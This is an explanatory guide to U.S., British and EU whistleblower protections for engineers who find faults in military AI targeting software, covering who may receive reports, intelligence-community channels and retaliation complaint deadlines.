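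An engineer could have spotted that gap by asking in a design meeting who checks the date on the record. If the specification assigned the check to the software, the missing check is a defect she can document. If it assigned the check to analysts, she can compare the number of records with the number of analysts. If it assigned the check to nobody, she should get that in writing before the system goes into service.

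### How often people err without AI

People also misidentify targets without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin", according to TRT World. The error at Minab also began in a neglected database, so better software might have prevented both strikes.

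The available error rates also show that people often make mistakes. In the Army evaluations of Maven, human analysts misidentified 16% of objects, and in the West Point experiment, cadets got 23% of the practice aircraft wrong. These rates can't be compared directly with each other or with Lavender's reported 10%, because the three figures measure different things. It is usually easier to tell whether an object is a truck than whether a man belongs to an armed group, and an analyst who mislabels a truck hasn't yet approved a strike on it. Only the Army evaluations compared people and software on the same task, and as of 2024 the software did worse.

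Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more wrong strikes if it produces more targets. Suppose analysts working alone propose 100 targets a week and get 16 wrong. With the software, the same analysts propose 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The error rate has fallen from 16% to 10%, but the number of wrong targets has risen more than sixfold. If the military would have struck 1,000 targets anyway, the software has prevented 60 mistakes. If it strikes the extra 900 only because the software makes them available, the software has added 84 mistakes. Which comparison is right depends on the war. Neither includes the lives that a shorter campaign could save.

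People and software can also make mistakes in different patterns. Ten analysts who work separately won't all misread the same photograph, and one may correct another, but a model that confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers will do so for every unit that uses it. Human errors can also spread if someone enters them in a shared database that others rely on for years.

The reply is strongest against the claim that AI-assisted targeting must be worse than what came before. No published comparison of complete strike decisions, with and without AI, supports or refutes that claim. But the reply does not show that human review is a reliable safeguard. If trained people misidentify about a fifth of what they look at, an agency that answers every concern about its model by pointing to the human approver is relying on someone who will also make a fair number of mistakes.

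## Deciding whether a concern is protected and who may receive it

When reviewers keep missing a system's errors, an engineer who knows why may be the only person able to report the problem. American law protects her from reprisal only if she reports certain kinds of wrongdoing to an authorised recipient, meaning a person or office that the statute lists or allows. A true and important report can fail either condition. The rules below are for unclassified reports, since she can report classified material to far fewer people.

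### What the contractor statute covers

The main law for employees of defence contractors is section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, usually written 10 U.S.C. 4701. It covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and it protects reports of:

- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract or grant;
- a gross waste of Pentagon funds;
- an abuse of authority relating to a Pentagon contract or grant;
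- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a Pentagon contract or grant;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The statute defines only one of these terms, abuse of authority, as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of a contract. Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military*, a guide to the similar law for service members, defines gross mismanagement as arbitrary actions that significantly obstruct an agency's mission, and gross waste as spending far out of proportion to the expected benefit. According to the National Law Review's *A Guide for Defense Contract Whistleblowers* (2024), trivial breaches of the law don't qualify, nor do management or spending decisions about which reasonable people could differ. A manager who picks a slow database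 has probably made a debatable choice, but shipping targeting software that failed its acceptance test, without giving a reason, is much closer to gross mismanagement.

The danger category is the only one that doesn't mention Pentagon money or contracts. That may help staff of commercial AI companies, who often can't tie their work on a general-purpose model to a particular contract. Their employer must still be a contractor, subcontractor or grantee, and they must report a specific danger, not merely that their model runs inside Maven.

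The statute doesn't protect an intelligence contractor's employee whose report relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working for such an agency. An engineer who found a fault in Maven under a contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would therefore need other protection. The statute could cover her if she found the same fault under a contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and her report didn't relate to an intelligence agency's activities.

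The engineer must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of wrongdoing, but she doesn't have to be right. Section 4701 doesn't define reasonable belief. In a Pentagon memo on civil servants, the Department of War's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Positions* (2026), the test is whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. The inspector general applies the same test to service members, and a contractor's employee should probably expect a similar one. An engineer who could easily have checked her suspicion but didn't is in a weaker position than one who checked and was misled.

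The statute protects a report to any of these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a Pentagon employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor or subcontractor whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

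The last entry allows an engineer to report inside the company first, but only to certain people. A compliance officer clearly qualifies, but a team lead who only assigns tasks may not. In April 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office (DoD OIG) published an investigation of a complaint involving internal reports of this kind. The complainant alleged that Honeywell had told its subcontractor to remove them from a defence contract after they reported falsified time, neglected security duties and other matters to Honeywell officials.

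### How the three laws differ

Civil servants and service members have their own statutes. The categories of wrongdoing are nearly the same, but the recipients are not.

| | Contractors' employees (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Civil servants (5 U.S.C. 2302) | Service members (10 U.S.C. 1034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of Pentagon contractors, subcontractors and grantees, with an exception for intelligence work | Most civil servants and applicants, but not those in intelligence agencies | Members of the armed forces |
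| What counts | The five categories above; a violation must relate to a Pentagon contract or grant | The same categories, with any violation of law, rule or regulation | The same categories, with any violation of law or regulation, plus certain threats of violence or damage to property |
| Who may receive it | The seven kinds of recipient above | Anyone, if no law specifically prohibits the disclosure and no executive order requires secrecy | Congress, inspectors general, investigators and law enforcement, the chain of command, courts-martial and other designated offices |
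| Is the press included? | No | Yes, within those limits | No |

Civil servants can make protected disclosures to the press because the main clause of their whistleblower law does not specify a recipient. If a civil servant and a contractor's engineer tell a reporter about the same unclassified fault, only the civil servant may be protected. Her disclosure could still violate export-control law, which can restrict technical data on weapons even when the data is unclassified.

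The laws also treat refusal differently. Civil servants are protected if they refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Service members have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, but the Government Accountability Project warns that their whistleblower law protects them only for reporting such an order, not for refusing it. Section 4701 doesn't mention refusal, so a contractor's engineer who declines to merge an unlawful change should also report the reason to an authorised recipient.

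A service member's report keeps its protection even if it was oral or part of the member's normal duties, regardless of motive. The contractor statute does not address these points. An engineer whose job is to file defects should therefore make clear that she is reporting wrongdoing, because a ticket that reads "confirmation dialog missing" looks like any other bug report.

Since the summer of 2026, civil servants in Schedule Policy/Career, a new class for career staff in posts that influence policy, have had fewer ways to seek a remedy for reprisal. They keep the same formal protections, but they must seek a remedy inside the Pentagon and can't use the two independent bodies that serve other civil servants.

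### A removed confirmation step

Suppose a company supplies the Army with software that recommends targets. Paragraph 3.4.2 of the contract specification requires a user to confirm each target before the software sends it to the unit that will fire. Release 7.1 sends each target after ten seconds unless the user cancels. An engineer notices the change, and her managers decline to restore the confirmation step because users found it slow. The project involves no classified or intelligence work.

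Her concern must first fit a category on the statute's list. Removing the safeguard breaches the contract, but breach of contract isn't on the list. She should find out whether the company told the Army that release 7.1 met the specification, or billed for it as though it did. Either could violate the False Claims Act, which forbids false claims for government money, and the list does include violations of law related to the contract. (The act also lets people sue on the government's behalf and often keep 10 to 30 percent of what they recover, though not every case qualifies.) The concern might also count as gross mismanagement, since the managers know they are shipping a targeting tool without a required safeguard. The danger category may fit if, for example, the Army is about to test the release on a range beside a public road.

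Before she reports, she should check whether the Army agreed to the change. If the contracting officer, the official with authority to change the contract, has already deleted paragraph 3.4.2, there is no breach. If she finds no modification in the contract file and her manager can't point to one when asked, her belief that there was a breach is probably reasonable. A signed waiver that later turns up in a file she couldn't open doesn't make that belief unreasonable.

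She needs only the paragraph number, the release number and date, the record of who approved the code change, a test that shows the target going out after ten seconds, and the managers' refusal. If they refused in a meeting, she can send them a polite email recording their decision. She should leave the originals where they are, because the statute protects her for disclosing information to certain people but doesn't mention copying company files or sending a controlled specification to a private email account. She can list where each record is and let investigators collect it, since the inspector general has broad access to Pentagon programmes and can subpoena documents and testimony, according to DoW OIG's *About the DoW Office of Inspector General*. A dated timeline in her own words, without restricted technical details, is much safer to keep at home than the specification.

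The statute sets no order in which she must approach the recipients. Since her managers have refused, the company's compliance office is a reasonable next step, and a written report there is protected if the office handles misconduct. If it does nothing within a week or two, the contracting officer is probably the most useful person to tell, because the specification is the Army's and the officer can say whether it has changed and insist that the company meet it. The inspector general comes next, or first if the contracting officer seems to have knowingly ignored the change or somebody might delete the logs. If the release goes into service on Friday, she should write to the contracting officer and the inspector general on the same day. She can also go to Congress or the Government Accountability Office from the start, but neither can quickly order a company to restore a button.

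Several mistakes could cost her the protection:

- She tells a reporter or posts about it online. Her earlier report to the compliance office stays protected, but the company could punish her for the post.
- She warns only the analysts who use the tool. That may be the kindest thing to do, but they aren't authorised recipients unless they help to oversee the contract.
- She writes that the company "lets AI choose who dies". Investigators can't check that, and it reads as an objection to military AI. A report that release 7.1 lacks the confirmation in paragraph 3.4.2, and that the company certified the release anyway, takes them an hour to test.
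- She adds a claim that she knows is false to make the report sound more urgent.

A nondisclosure agreement doesn't remove her protection, because no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights in section 4701. Government Accountability Project advises people to see an experienced lawyer before they report. That seems right here, because choosing the category is a legal question and she may have only one good chance to frame her concern.

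### When no rule forbids it

Now suppose the Army amends the contract and deletes paragraph 3.4.2. The software and the risk to anyone it wrongly selects stay the same, but the engineer has lost her strongest ground for protection. American policy doesn't generally require a person to confirm each target, and decision-support software falls outside the directive on autonomous weapons. If she reports that the change is unethical, section 4701 almost certainly doesn't protect her. She can still write to her representative in Congress, but the statute wouldn't stop her employer from dismissing her for it.

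One argument for drawing the line here is that elected and appointed officials decide how the armed forces fight, and if the law protected every objection, judges in employment disputes would have to rule on military policy. The resulting gap in protection matters little where regulations are detailed, but the rules for decision-support software are so sparse that it leaves out many of the most serious concerns about a tool like Maven.

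Some objections do involve a broken rule. Government Accountability Project gives the example of a platoon leader who thinks a schedule for night training with live ammunition is too aggressive. That is only an opinion until the leader finds that the plan violates mandatory requirements for lighting or medical cover. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the Army relies too much on a model might find that nobody is doing the performance monitoring that the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction requires. She can then report that. If she finds no rule, she may still be right about the ethics, but she shouldn't count on the whistleblower laws to protect her.

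### Civilians abroad and the law of war

Section 4701 doesn't define "public", so it is uncertain whether danger to foreign civilians counts as danger to "public" safety. Nothing in the text limits the word to Americans, and Congress could easily have added such a limit. Government Accountability Project's examples for the same phrase in the military statute include units ordered to use unsafe equipment, so the group doesn't limit the phrase to civilians at home, though this is an advocacy group's reading and not a court's. A company could reply that Congress had the American public in mind when it wrote a law about American contracts, and that lawful strikes often put some civilians at risk.

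The danger must also be specific. If an engineer had known before the war with Iran that the targeting database listed the school in Minab as part of a military base, the danger would have been very specific, because it involved a named building with children in it every weekday. A warning that AI targeting endangers Iranian civilians would have been too general, however "public" is interpreted. Because the meaning of "public" is in doubt, an engineer should add a second category if the facts support one. For example, a company that skipped a required check on old records may also have broken a rule related to its contract.

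The Pentagon's 2020 law-of-war directive, Directive 2311.01, requires contractor personnel who are assigned to or accompany a military component to report possible violations of the law of war through the chain of command. This requirement seems to cover a technician who maintains targeting software at a base in the Gulf, but probably not a developer in Virginia.

A law that Congress passed in December 2019 may also cover the developer. It required the Pentagon to give specific guidance on monitoring and reporting gross violations of human rights to contractors whose work supports American forces deployed abroad. Coverage depends on what the contract supports, not where the engineer works. However, gross violations are acts such as torture, and a mistaken strike may not qualify. Both she and the technician should look for the reporting clause in the contract, since that is what binds their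 employer.

The directive requires a contractor's employee to report a suspected war crime to the unit commander, but section 4701 protects reports to a commander only if he helps to oversee the contract. The employee should therefore also send the same report to an inspector general.

### The hotline and the 2025 changes

Contractors' employees, civil servants and service members can all use the Pentagon inspector general's hotline. According to DoW OIG's *Administrative Investigations*, the unit that manages the hotline also runs a programme through which contractors disclose their own suspected violations, and has a coordinator who explains whistleblower protections. Platte B. Moring III has led the inspector general's office since the Senate confirmed him in December 2025 (DoW OIG, 2026). The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own inspectors general.

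On 30 September 2025 Hegseth ordered the military departments to change how they handle complaints. The Pentagon released his memo in a set that opens with an unrelated one on training, the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). The memo on complaints requires officials, as far as the law permits, to:

- decide within seven duty days whether a complaint is credible, then close it or open an investigation;
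- treat a complaint as non-credible if it arrives more than a year after the event, unless it offers new compelling evidence;
- close repeat complaints that contain no new facts, and track the people who file them;
- send the complainant, the subject of the complaint and the subject's commander an update every 14 days.

It also encourages the departments to explore using AI, with human oversight, to sort complaints. A report about careless human review could therefore go first to an AI system that itself depends on human review.

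Hegseth wrote that the intake of complaints was inefficient and inconsistent, and that he wanted faster and more predictable investigations with due process for the accused. In a speech the same day, quoted in Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025), he said that "complainers, ideologues and poor performers" had "weaponized" the process. The article gives his criticism some support, citing current and former officials who agreed that people can misuse complaints, and officials who knew of no earlier deadline for assessing one. Long investigations can also delay the promotion of someone who did nothing wrong.

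Critics doubt that the problem was large enough to justify the changes. In The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the Air Force, said he knew of no data showing a crisis of serial complaints. The article also notes that the inspector general was then investigating Hegseth's own use of the messaging app Signal. Two senior House Democrats, Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, argued in a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025) that seven days may be too short for a fair assessment, that the memo doesn't define "frivolous", and that telling the accused about an investigator's next steps invites retaliation and the destruction of evidence. Faith Williams of POGO said in Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that the credibility check and regular updates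 could help. But she thought the focus on repeat complainants reflected an assumption that complaints are false or malicious.

The critics' argument about anonymity seems weaker, because the inspector general memo doesn't mention anonymous complaints. Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints" in his speech, as MyBaseGuide reports, and some coverage described the memo as ending them. But a separate memo made the change, replacing anonymous reports with confidential ones in the military's equal-opportunity programme, which handles discrimination and sexual harassment. Military Times' *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* (2026) shows that the Navy applied the limit to that programme, and that commanders may still act on an anonymous report. An engineer who reports a missing safeguard to the hotline isn't using the equal-opportunity programme.

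The Army put the changes into effect with a directive in March 2026. According to STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026), credible information must be attributable or corroborated and enough to make a reasonable official inquire further, which is far less than proof. An anonymous tip therefore needs details that somebody can corroborate, such as the release number and the paragraph of the specification. Under the Army's version, the updates can't name witnesses or summarise evidence, which answers part of the Democrats' objection to them. But an Army inspector general who refers a credible complaint to a command can't direct what the command does with it.

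The seven-day check is a reason for a contractor's engineer to prefer the Pentagon's hotline to an Army inspector general, because cases that the hotline sends to the Army for action are exempt from it. The hotline may still hand her case to the Army, so she should write the report for an official who has a week to review it and no background in software.

The one-year limit could be a particular problem for software, because faults often stay hidden for longer than that. If someone removed a safety check in November 2025 and an engineer found the change in January 2027, an official could close her complaint because 14 months had passed. She should report the latest release without the check and the latest invoice for that release, as well as the original change.

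## Reporting classified information and intelligence work

No American whistleblower law protects a person who gives classified information to the press or the public, however serious the wrongdoing. The general civil-service law protects some reports to journalists, but only if they contain no classified information. Radack's *Challenges in Defending National Security Whistleblowers* describes how prosecutors have increasingly used the Espionage Act of 1917 against people who make classified disclosures. Radack, a lawyer who has represented several of them, calls the offence "effectively a strict liability crime" because the defendant can't argue that the public needed to know. This is slightly overstated, since prosecutors must still prove that the person acted willfully, but a good motive is no defence.

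Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, limits access to classified information to people who hold a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information for official work. An engineer's lawyer, or a friend on another programme, may hold the same top-secret clearance as she does and still have no right to hear classified details of her project. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. If she thinks they have done so, she can challenge the classification through official channels, but she can't treat the information as public in the meantime.

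An inspector general is usually the safest recipient. Since December 2024, the law has explicitly allowed people to give an intelligence inspector general classified information that they had no authority to see, provided they follow the security procedures. This could help an engineer who opens an error log and finds details of a programme she isn't cleared for. She still can't take the log home or keep a copy. She should file on a classified network or in person, and use an ordinary telephone only to ask how to deliver a classified complaint. Even a careful summary can be classified, because facts that are unclassified separately may be classified in combination.

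### The route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. The main current text is in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the statute. It defines an urgent concern as any of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
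- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or deliberately withholding such a fact;
- reprisal, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern.

The process has four steps:

1. The employee reports in writing to an inspector general, who must write down an oral account if she can't do so.
2. She confirms that she intends to report to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
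3. The inspector general sends the complaint and the decision to the head of the agency.
4. The agency head has 7 calendar days to forward both to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

If an engineer confirms on 1 March that she intends to take her complaint to the committees, they should have it by 21 March. Until December 2024, the 14 days began when the inspector general received the complaint, and an outline from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still describes that rule. An engineer who relied on the outline could file a complaint, never confirm her intention, and wait for a decision even though the 14 days had not started.

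The right inspector general depends on the employer. According to PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, staff and contractors of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and two other Pentagon intelligence agencies can report to the Pentagon's inspector general. They can also report to their own agency's inspector general, who must pass the complaint on within seven days, or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all the agencies and reports through the Director of National Intelligence.

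If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or sends on an inaccurate version, the employee may contact either intelligence committee directly. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice of her plan, then get and follow the agency head's directions for contacting the committee securely. At any point after filing, she may tell a member or staffer of either committee that she has filed a complaint and when. This reveals no classified information, and it lets the committee ask why the complaint hasn't arrived.

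### Where the route can be blocked

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, who did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it wasn't an urgent concern because it arose from a diplomatic call rather than an intelligence activity. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and the administration released the complaint in late September under public pressure.

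Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022). An agency's lawyers can no longer overrule them on that point, but the agency head still controls the security directions a complainant needs before approaching a committee.

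On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. By 9 June she had found the first allegation not credible and said she couldn't assess the second. The employee chose to go directly to the congressional intelligence committees, as the law allowed.

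The directions arrived on 30 January 2026, 235 days after Johnson's second memo. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that the inspector general's office had asked for them at least monthly. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, told Congress that the reasons for the delay included the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown, staff changes and trouble getting the Director's lawyers cleared to read the complaint. In December the White House counsel also began reviewing whether the president could withhold the material under executive privilege.

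Fox then took the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in Congress and on the intelligence committees, who had to hand it back after reading it. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers himself. Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they mishandled classified information in such a meeting, according to the Associated Press's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

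Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had acted as soon as she learned that the directions were outstanding. Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, wrote that he probably wouldn't have classed the complaint as an urgent concern. The Republican chairs of both committees also thought it had no merit, and they may be right. But the employee's right to reach the committees did not depend on whether the complaint was credible, and Gabbard, whom it accused, had to supply the directions. The statute for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies lets an agency head decide whether to declare a conflict of interest, which sends the complaint to more senior officials. The statute that governed this complaint has no such clause.

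An engineer with a concern about targeting software could still be waiting for those directions long after they had stopped being useful. If she had complained on the first day of the war with Iran, a 235-day delay would have ended more than six months after the 38 days of strikes that officials counted.

No court can review what the inspector general or the agency head does under the process. The Director can also stop an investigation by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees within seven days. The president can remove that inspector general after giving the committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government by June 2026. These facts are a good reason to notify a committee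 of the filing date, though they don't prove that an inspector general would mishandle a complaint about AI.

### What Congress changed in 2025 and may change next

The intelligence provisions of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), enacted in December 2025, left this route unchanged and include no section on whistleblowers. They do require analysts' training to cover how to report bias, politicisation and other breaches of analytic standards. That might help an analyst whose managers pressed her to accept a model's conclusion, but it adds no protection against reprisal.

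Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would address the delay by letting an employee contact the committees without directions if the Director hadn't provided them within seven calendar days. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) differs from the bill, saying that inspectors general would have to provide the guidance within seven days. The bill's wording is better for the employee, because she could contact the committees even if every official missed the deadline.

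Section 306 would amend the statutes for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and the CIA, but not the separate statute for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. A contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who reported to the Pentagon's inspector general could still wait indefinitely. If the section becomes law, she would do better to report to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The bill would also require agencies to tell the committees when they refer a current or former intelligence employee for prosecution, so the committees would at least learn of a referral aimed at someone who had complained.

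None of this appears to be law as of early December 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). The previous intelligence act passed as part of the annual defence bill, and in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of this year's defence bill as uncertain.

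### When a failed algorithm is an urgent concern

The definition of an urgent concern does not mention software, and no public decision appears to apply it to an AI system. But the definition covers serious deficiencies in an intelligence activity, and a deficiency need not break any rule. If the lack of a confirmation step caused serious errors in an intelligence agency's work, an engineer could at least argue that it was a serious deficiency, even if no contract or regulation required the step.

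The table gives likely answers for five hypothetical cases. The inspector general would decide each one.

| What happened | Urgent concern? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An update triples a model's error rate, and managers keep using it on live intelligence without telling analysts | Probably | It is a serious deficiency in how the agency operates |
| A contractor removes a required confirmation step from an intelligence agency's tool without permission | Probably, if the effect is serious | The agency has lost a safeguard that it required |
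| After testing, an agency's leaders decide that analysts no longer need to confirm each label | Probably not | It looks like a difference of opinion about policy |
| An official tells a committee that analysts confirm every label, but the software sends them automatically | Yes, if the fact matters to the committee's work | It is a false statement to Congress |
| Army software with the same fault selects targets, and no intelligence agency is involved | Doubtful | It may be a military operation and not an intelligence activity |

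The fourth case, a false statement to Congress, depends least on anyone's opinion about AI. An engineer would need the official's statement and a test showing that the software sends a label when nobody responds. A false assurance to a newspaper wouldn't count.

The fifth case could matter a good deal for Maven, now that the Pentagon has ordered Maven's oversight moved out of an intelligence agency. A model that labels satellite images for analysts is still plausibly part of an intelligence activity. Software that passes a chosen target to an artillery unit is harder to describe that way, and an engineer who works on it should use the Pentagon hotline's classified channel. The statute for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies also still uses an older definition that requires the activity to involve classified information, so she should state in her complaint whether the activity does.

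As with an unclassified report, an engineer should give the inspector general facts to verify and leave out her views on autonomy. The Senate bill would make this easier by requiring labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting and a review of how intelligence agencies use AI for that purpose. A missing label would then violate a policy, which would make the complaint harder to dismiss as a matter of opinion.

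### Protection for employees and contractors

The 1998 act set out a way to report concerns to Congress but, as Radack points out, did not protect people from reprisal for using it. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 added some protection in October 2012. It barred intelligence agencies from punishing employees for protected disclosures, and barred all agencies from using a person's security clearance to retaliate. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014.

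An official summary, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, explains that the directive covers contractors' employees when an agency acts against their clearance, but doesn't protect reports to the press. It lists the company's own misconduct officer among the people who can receive reports from contractors' employees. An engineer could reveal classified details to that officer only if the officer had the right clearance and a need to know.

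Radack identifies further gaps in the directive. It doesn't cover members of the armed forces, who have their own statute, and it doesn't apply when an agency head dismisses someone on national security grounds. It also provides no outside recipient for reports if the approved channels fail.

Intelligence contractors once had stronger protection than this but lost it. The Intercept reported in 2015 that the defence act for fiscal 2008 had protected all Pentagon contractors' employees, including those working for the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They could challenge a reprisal and eventually take the case to a jury. The defence act for fiscal 2013 extended protection for other contractors' staff but excluded intelligence work, an exclusion that remains in the present contractor statute. The change affected a large workforce, as 483,263 contractors held top-secret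 clearances in 2012.

The Intercept reported no reason from Congress for the exclusion. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, came closest to giving one in 2015, when he said that a contractor's employee doesn't work for the government, so the government can't simply decide whether the company may dismiss her. The same is true of a contractor's engineer who designs trucks for the Army, yet Congress protects her. A better argument would be that a jury trial might expose secrets. Government Accountability Project told The Intercept that the five years of protection had brought neither a flood of lawsuits nor more leaks. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that a bill to restore the protection should "absolutely" go forward.

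Congress restored part of this protection in January 2018, in a law that renewed surveillance powers. The law forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' employees who report broadly the same kinds of wrongdoing as the ordinary contractor statute covers. They can report to inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the contracting agency, or the intelligence committees, among others. Government Accountability Project claims credit in *National Security* for winning statutory protection for hundreds of thousands of intelligence contractors. Unlike the 2008 law, the 2018 law leaves enforcement to the president and gives employees no jury trial.

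An engineer who finds a fault in a model built for an intelligence agency is therefore better placed than she would have been in 2015. But she can report it to fewer recipients than an engineer on an ordinary Pentagon contract can, and she has a weaker remedy if her employer fires her.

### Britain, the European Union and the Tshwane Principles

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects many British whistleblowers, including civilian staff at the Ministry of Defence and engineers at its suppliers, but it excludes staff of the intelligence services MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. A report is not protected if the person commits a crime by making it.

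The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many such reports a crime. A current or former member of the intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and for government contractors, prosecutors must generally show that the disclosure was damaging. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, couldn't defend himself by arguing that his disclosures were in the public interest. The judges reasoned that he could have asked for permission to disclose and challenged a refusal in court. British law offers more in this respect than the American act, which rules out judicial review, though few people are likely to bring such a challenge.

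The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows British intelligence staff to give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, without breaching their duty of secrecy. An engineer at GCHQ could use this route if software was selecting people for interception without a required human check. It is less useful for faults in targeting software that don't involve surveillance powers. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended an independent commissioner to investigate such concerns and a public-interest defence. The National Security Act 2023 replaced older secrecy laws without adopting either proposal.

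The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers broader protection in ordinary workplaces and can cover disclosures to the public, for example when there is an imminent danger. But it leaves national security to the member states and doesn't affect their rules on classified information. It also excludes reports about defence procurement unless specific EU law covers the contract. An engineer in France or Germany who works on military AI therefore has to rely mainly on national law.

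The Tshwane Principles, published in 2013 by civil-society groups and academic centres after consulting more than 500 experts, propose a more generous standard. They would protect people who report violations of human rights or the law of war, dangers to public safety and several other kinds of wrongdoing, whatever their motive. They would also protect some disclosures of secret information to the public, provided that the person reveals no more than necessary and reasonably believes that the public interest outweighs the harm. The person must normally have tried an official channel first and received no effective response within a reasonable time, unless there was a strong reason not to try, such as a serious and imminent danger to life.

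An engineer who knew that a school was on a target list, and whose complaint had received no answer, could have a strong case under that standard for telling a reporter. American law would give her no defence. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed the principles in 2013, but they bind no government. The usual objection to letting her disclose is that she can't judge the harm, because she may not know that a single photograph would reveal which satellite took it or which informant is at risk. That is a serious reason to make her go to an official first and to limit what she reveals, but a much less convincing reason to make her wait 235 days for permission to speak to a congressional committee.

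## Responding to retaliation

An engineer who reports a real violation to the right person can still lose her job the next week. The law lets her challenge the dismissal only after it happens, through a process that she has to start herself and that can last for years.

### The contractor's complaint, date by date

Suppose the engineer who reported that release 7.1 had lost its confirmation step is dismissed by her company on 1 March 2027 and files a reprisal complaint with the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 June. The table shows how the time limits in section 4701, the contractor statute, apply to her case.

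| Step | Time limit | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| She files a complaint with the inspector general | Three years from the reprisal | 1 June 2027 (the last possible day is 1 March 2030) |
| The inspector general rejects the complaint or reports findings | 180 days from receiving it | 28 November 2027 |
| The head of the agency orders a remedy or denies one | 30 days from receiving the report | 28 December 2027 |
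| She may sue the company | When the agency denies relief, or after 210 days without an order | 28 December 2027 at the latest |
| Her right to sue ends | Two years after she could first sue | 28 December 2029 at the latest |

Under DFARS, the Pentagon's contracting regulation, an engineer can sue over retaliation once the agency denies her relief or 210 days pass without an order, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury.

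The wait can be longer than the table shows. If investigators can't finish in 180 days, U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4701* gives them up to 180 more, but only if the complainant agrees. If this engineer agreed to the full extension, she might have to wait until 25 June 2028 to sue. Agreeing could be worthwhile if the investigators are about to interview an important witness, because they can subpoena documents that she can't get without a lawsuit, and she can use their findings in court. Agreeing makes much less sense if nobody has contacted her for five months.

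The inspector general can turn down a complaint that is frivolous, doesn't describe a reprisal, or repeats a case the employee has already brought elsewhere. The employee should therefore talk to a lawyer before starting a separate case under state law.

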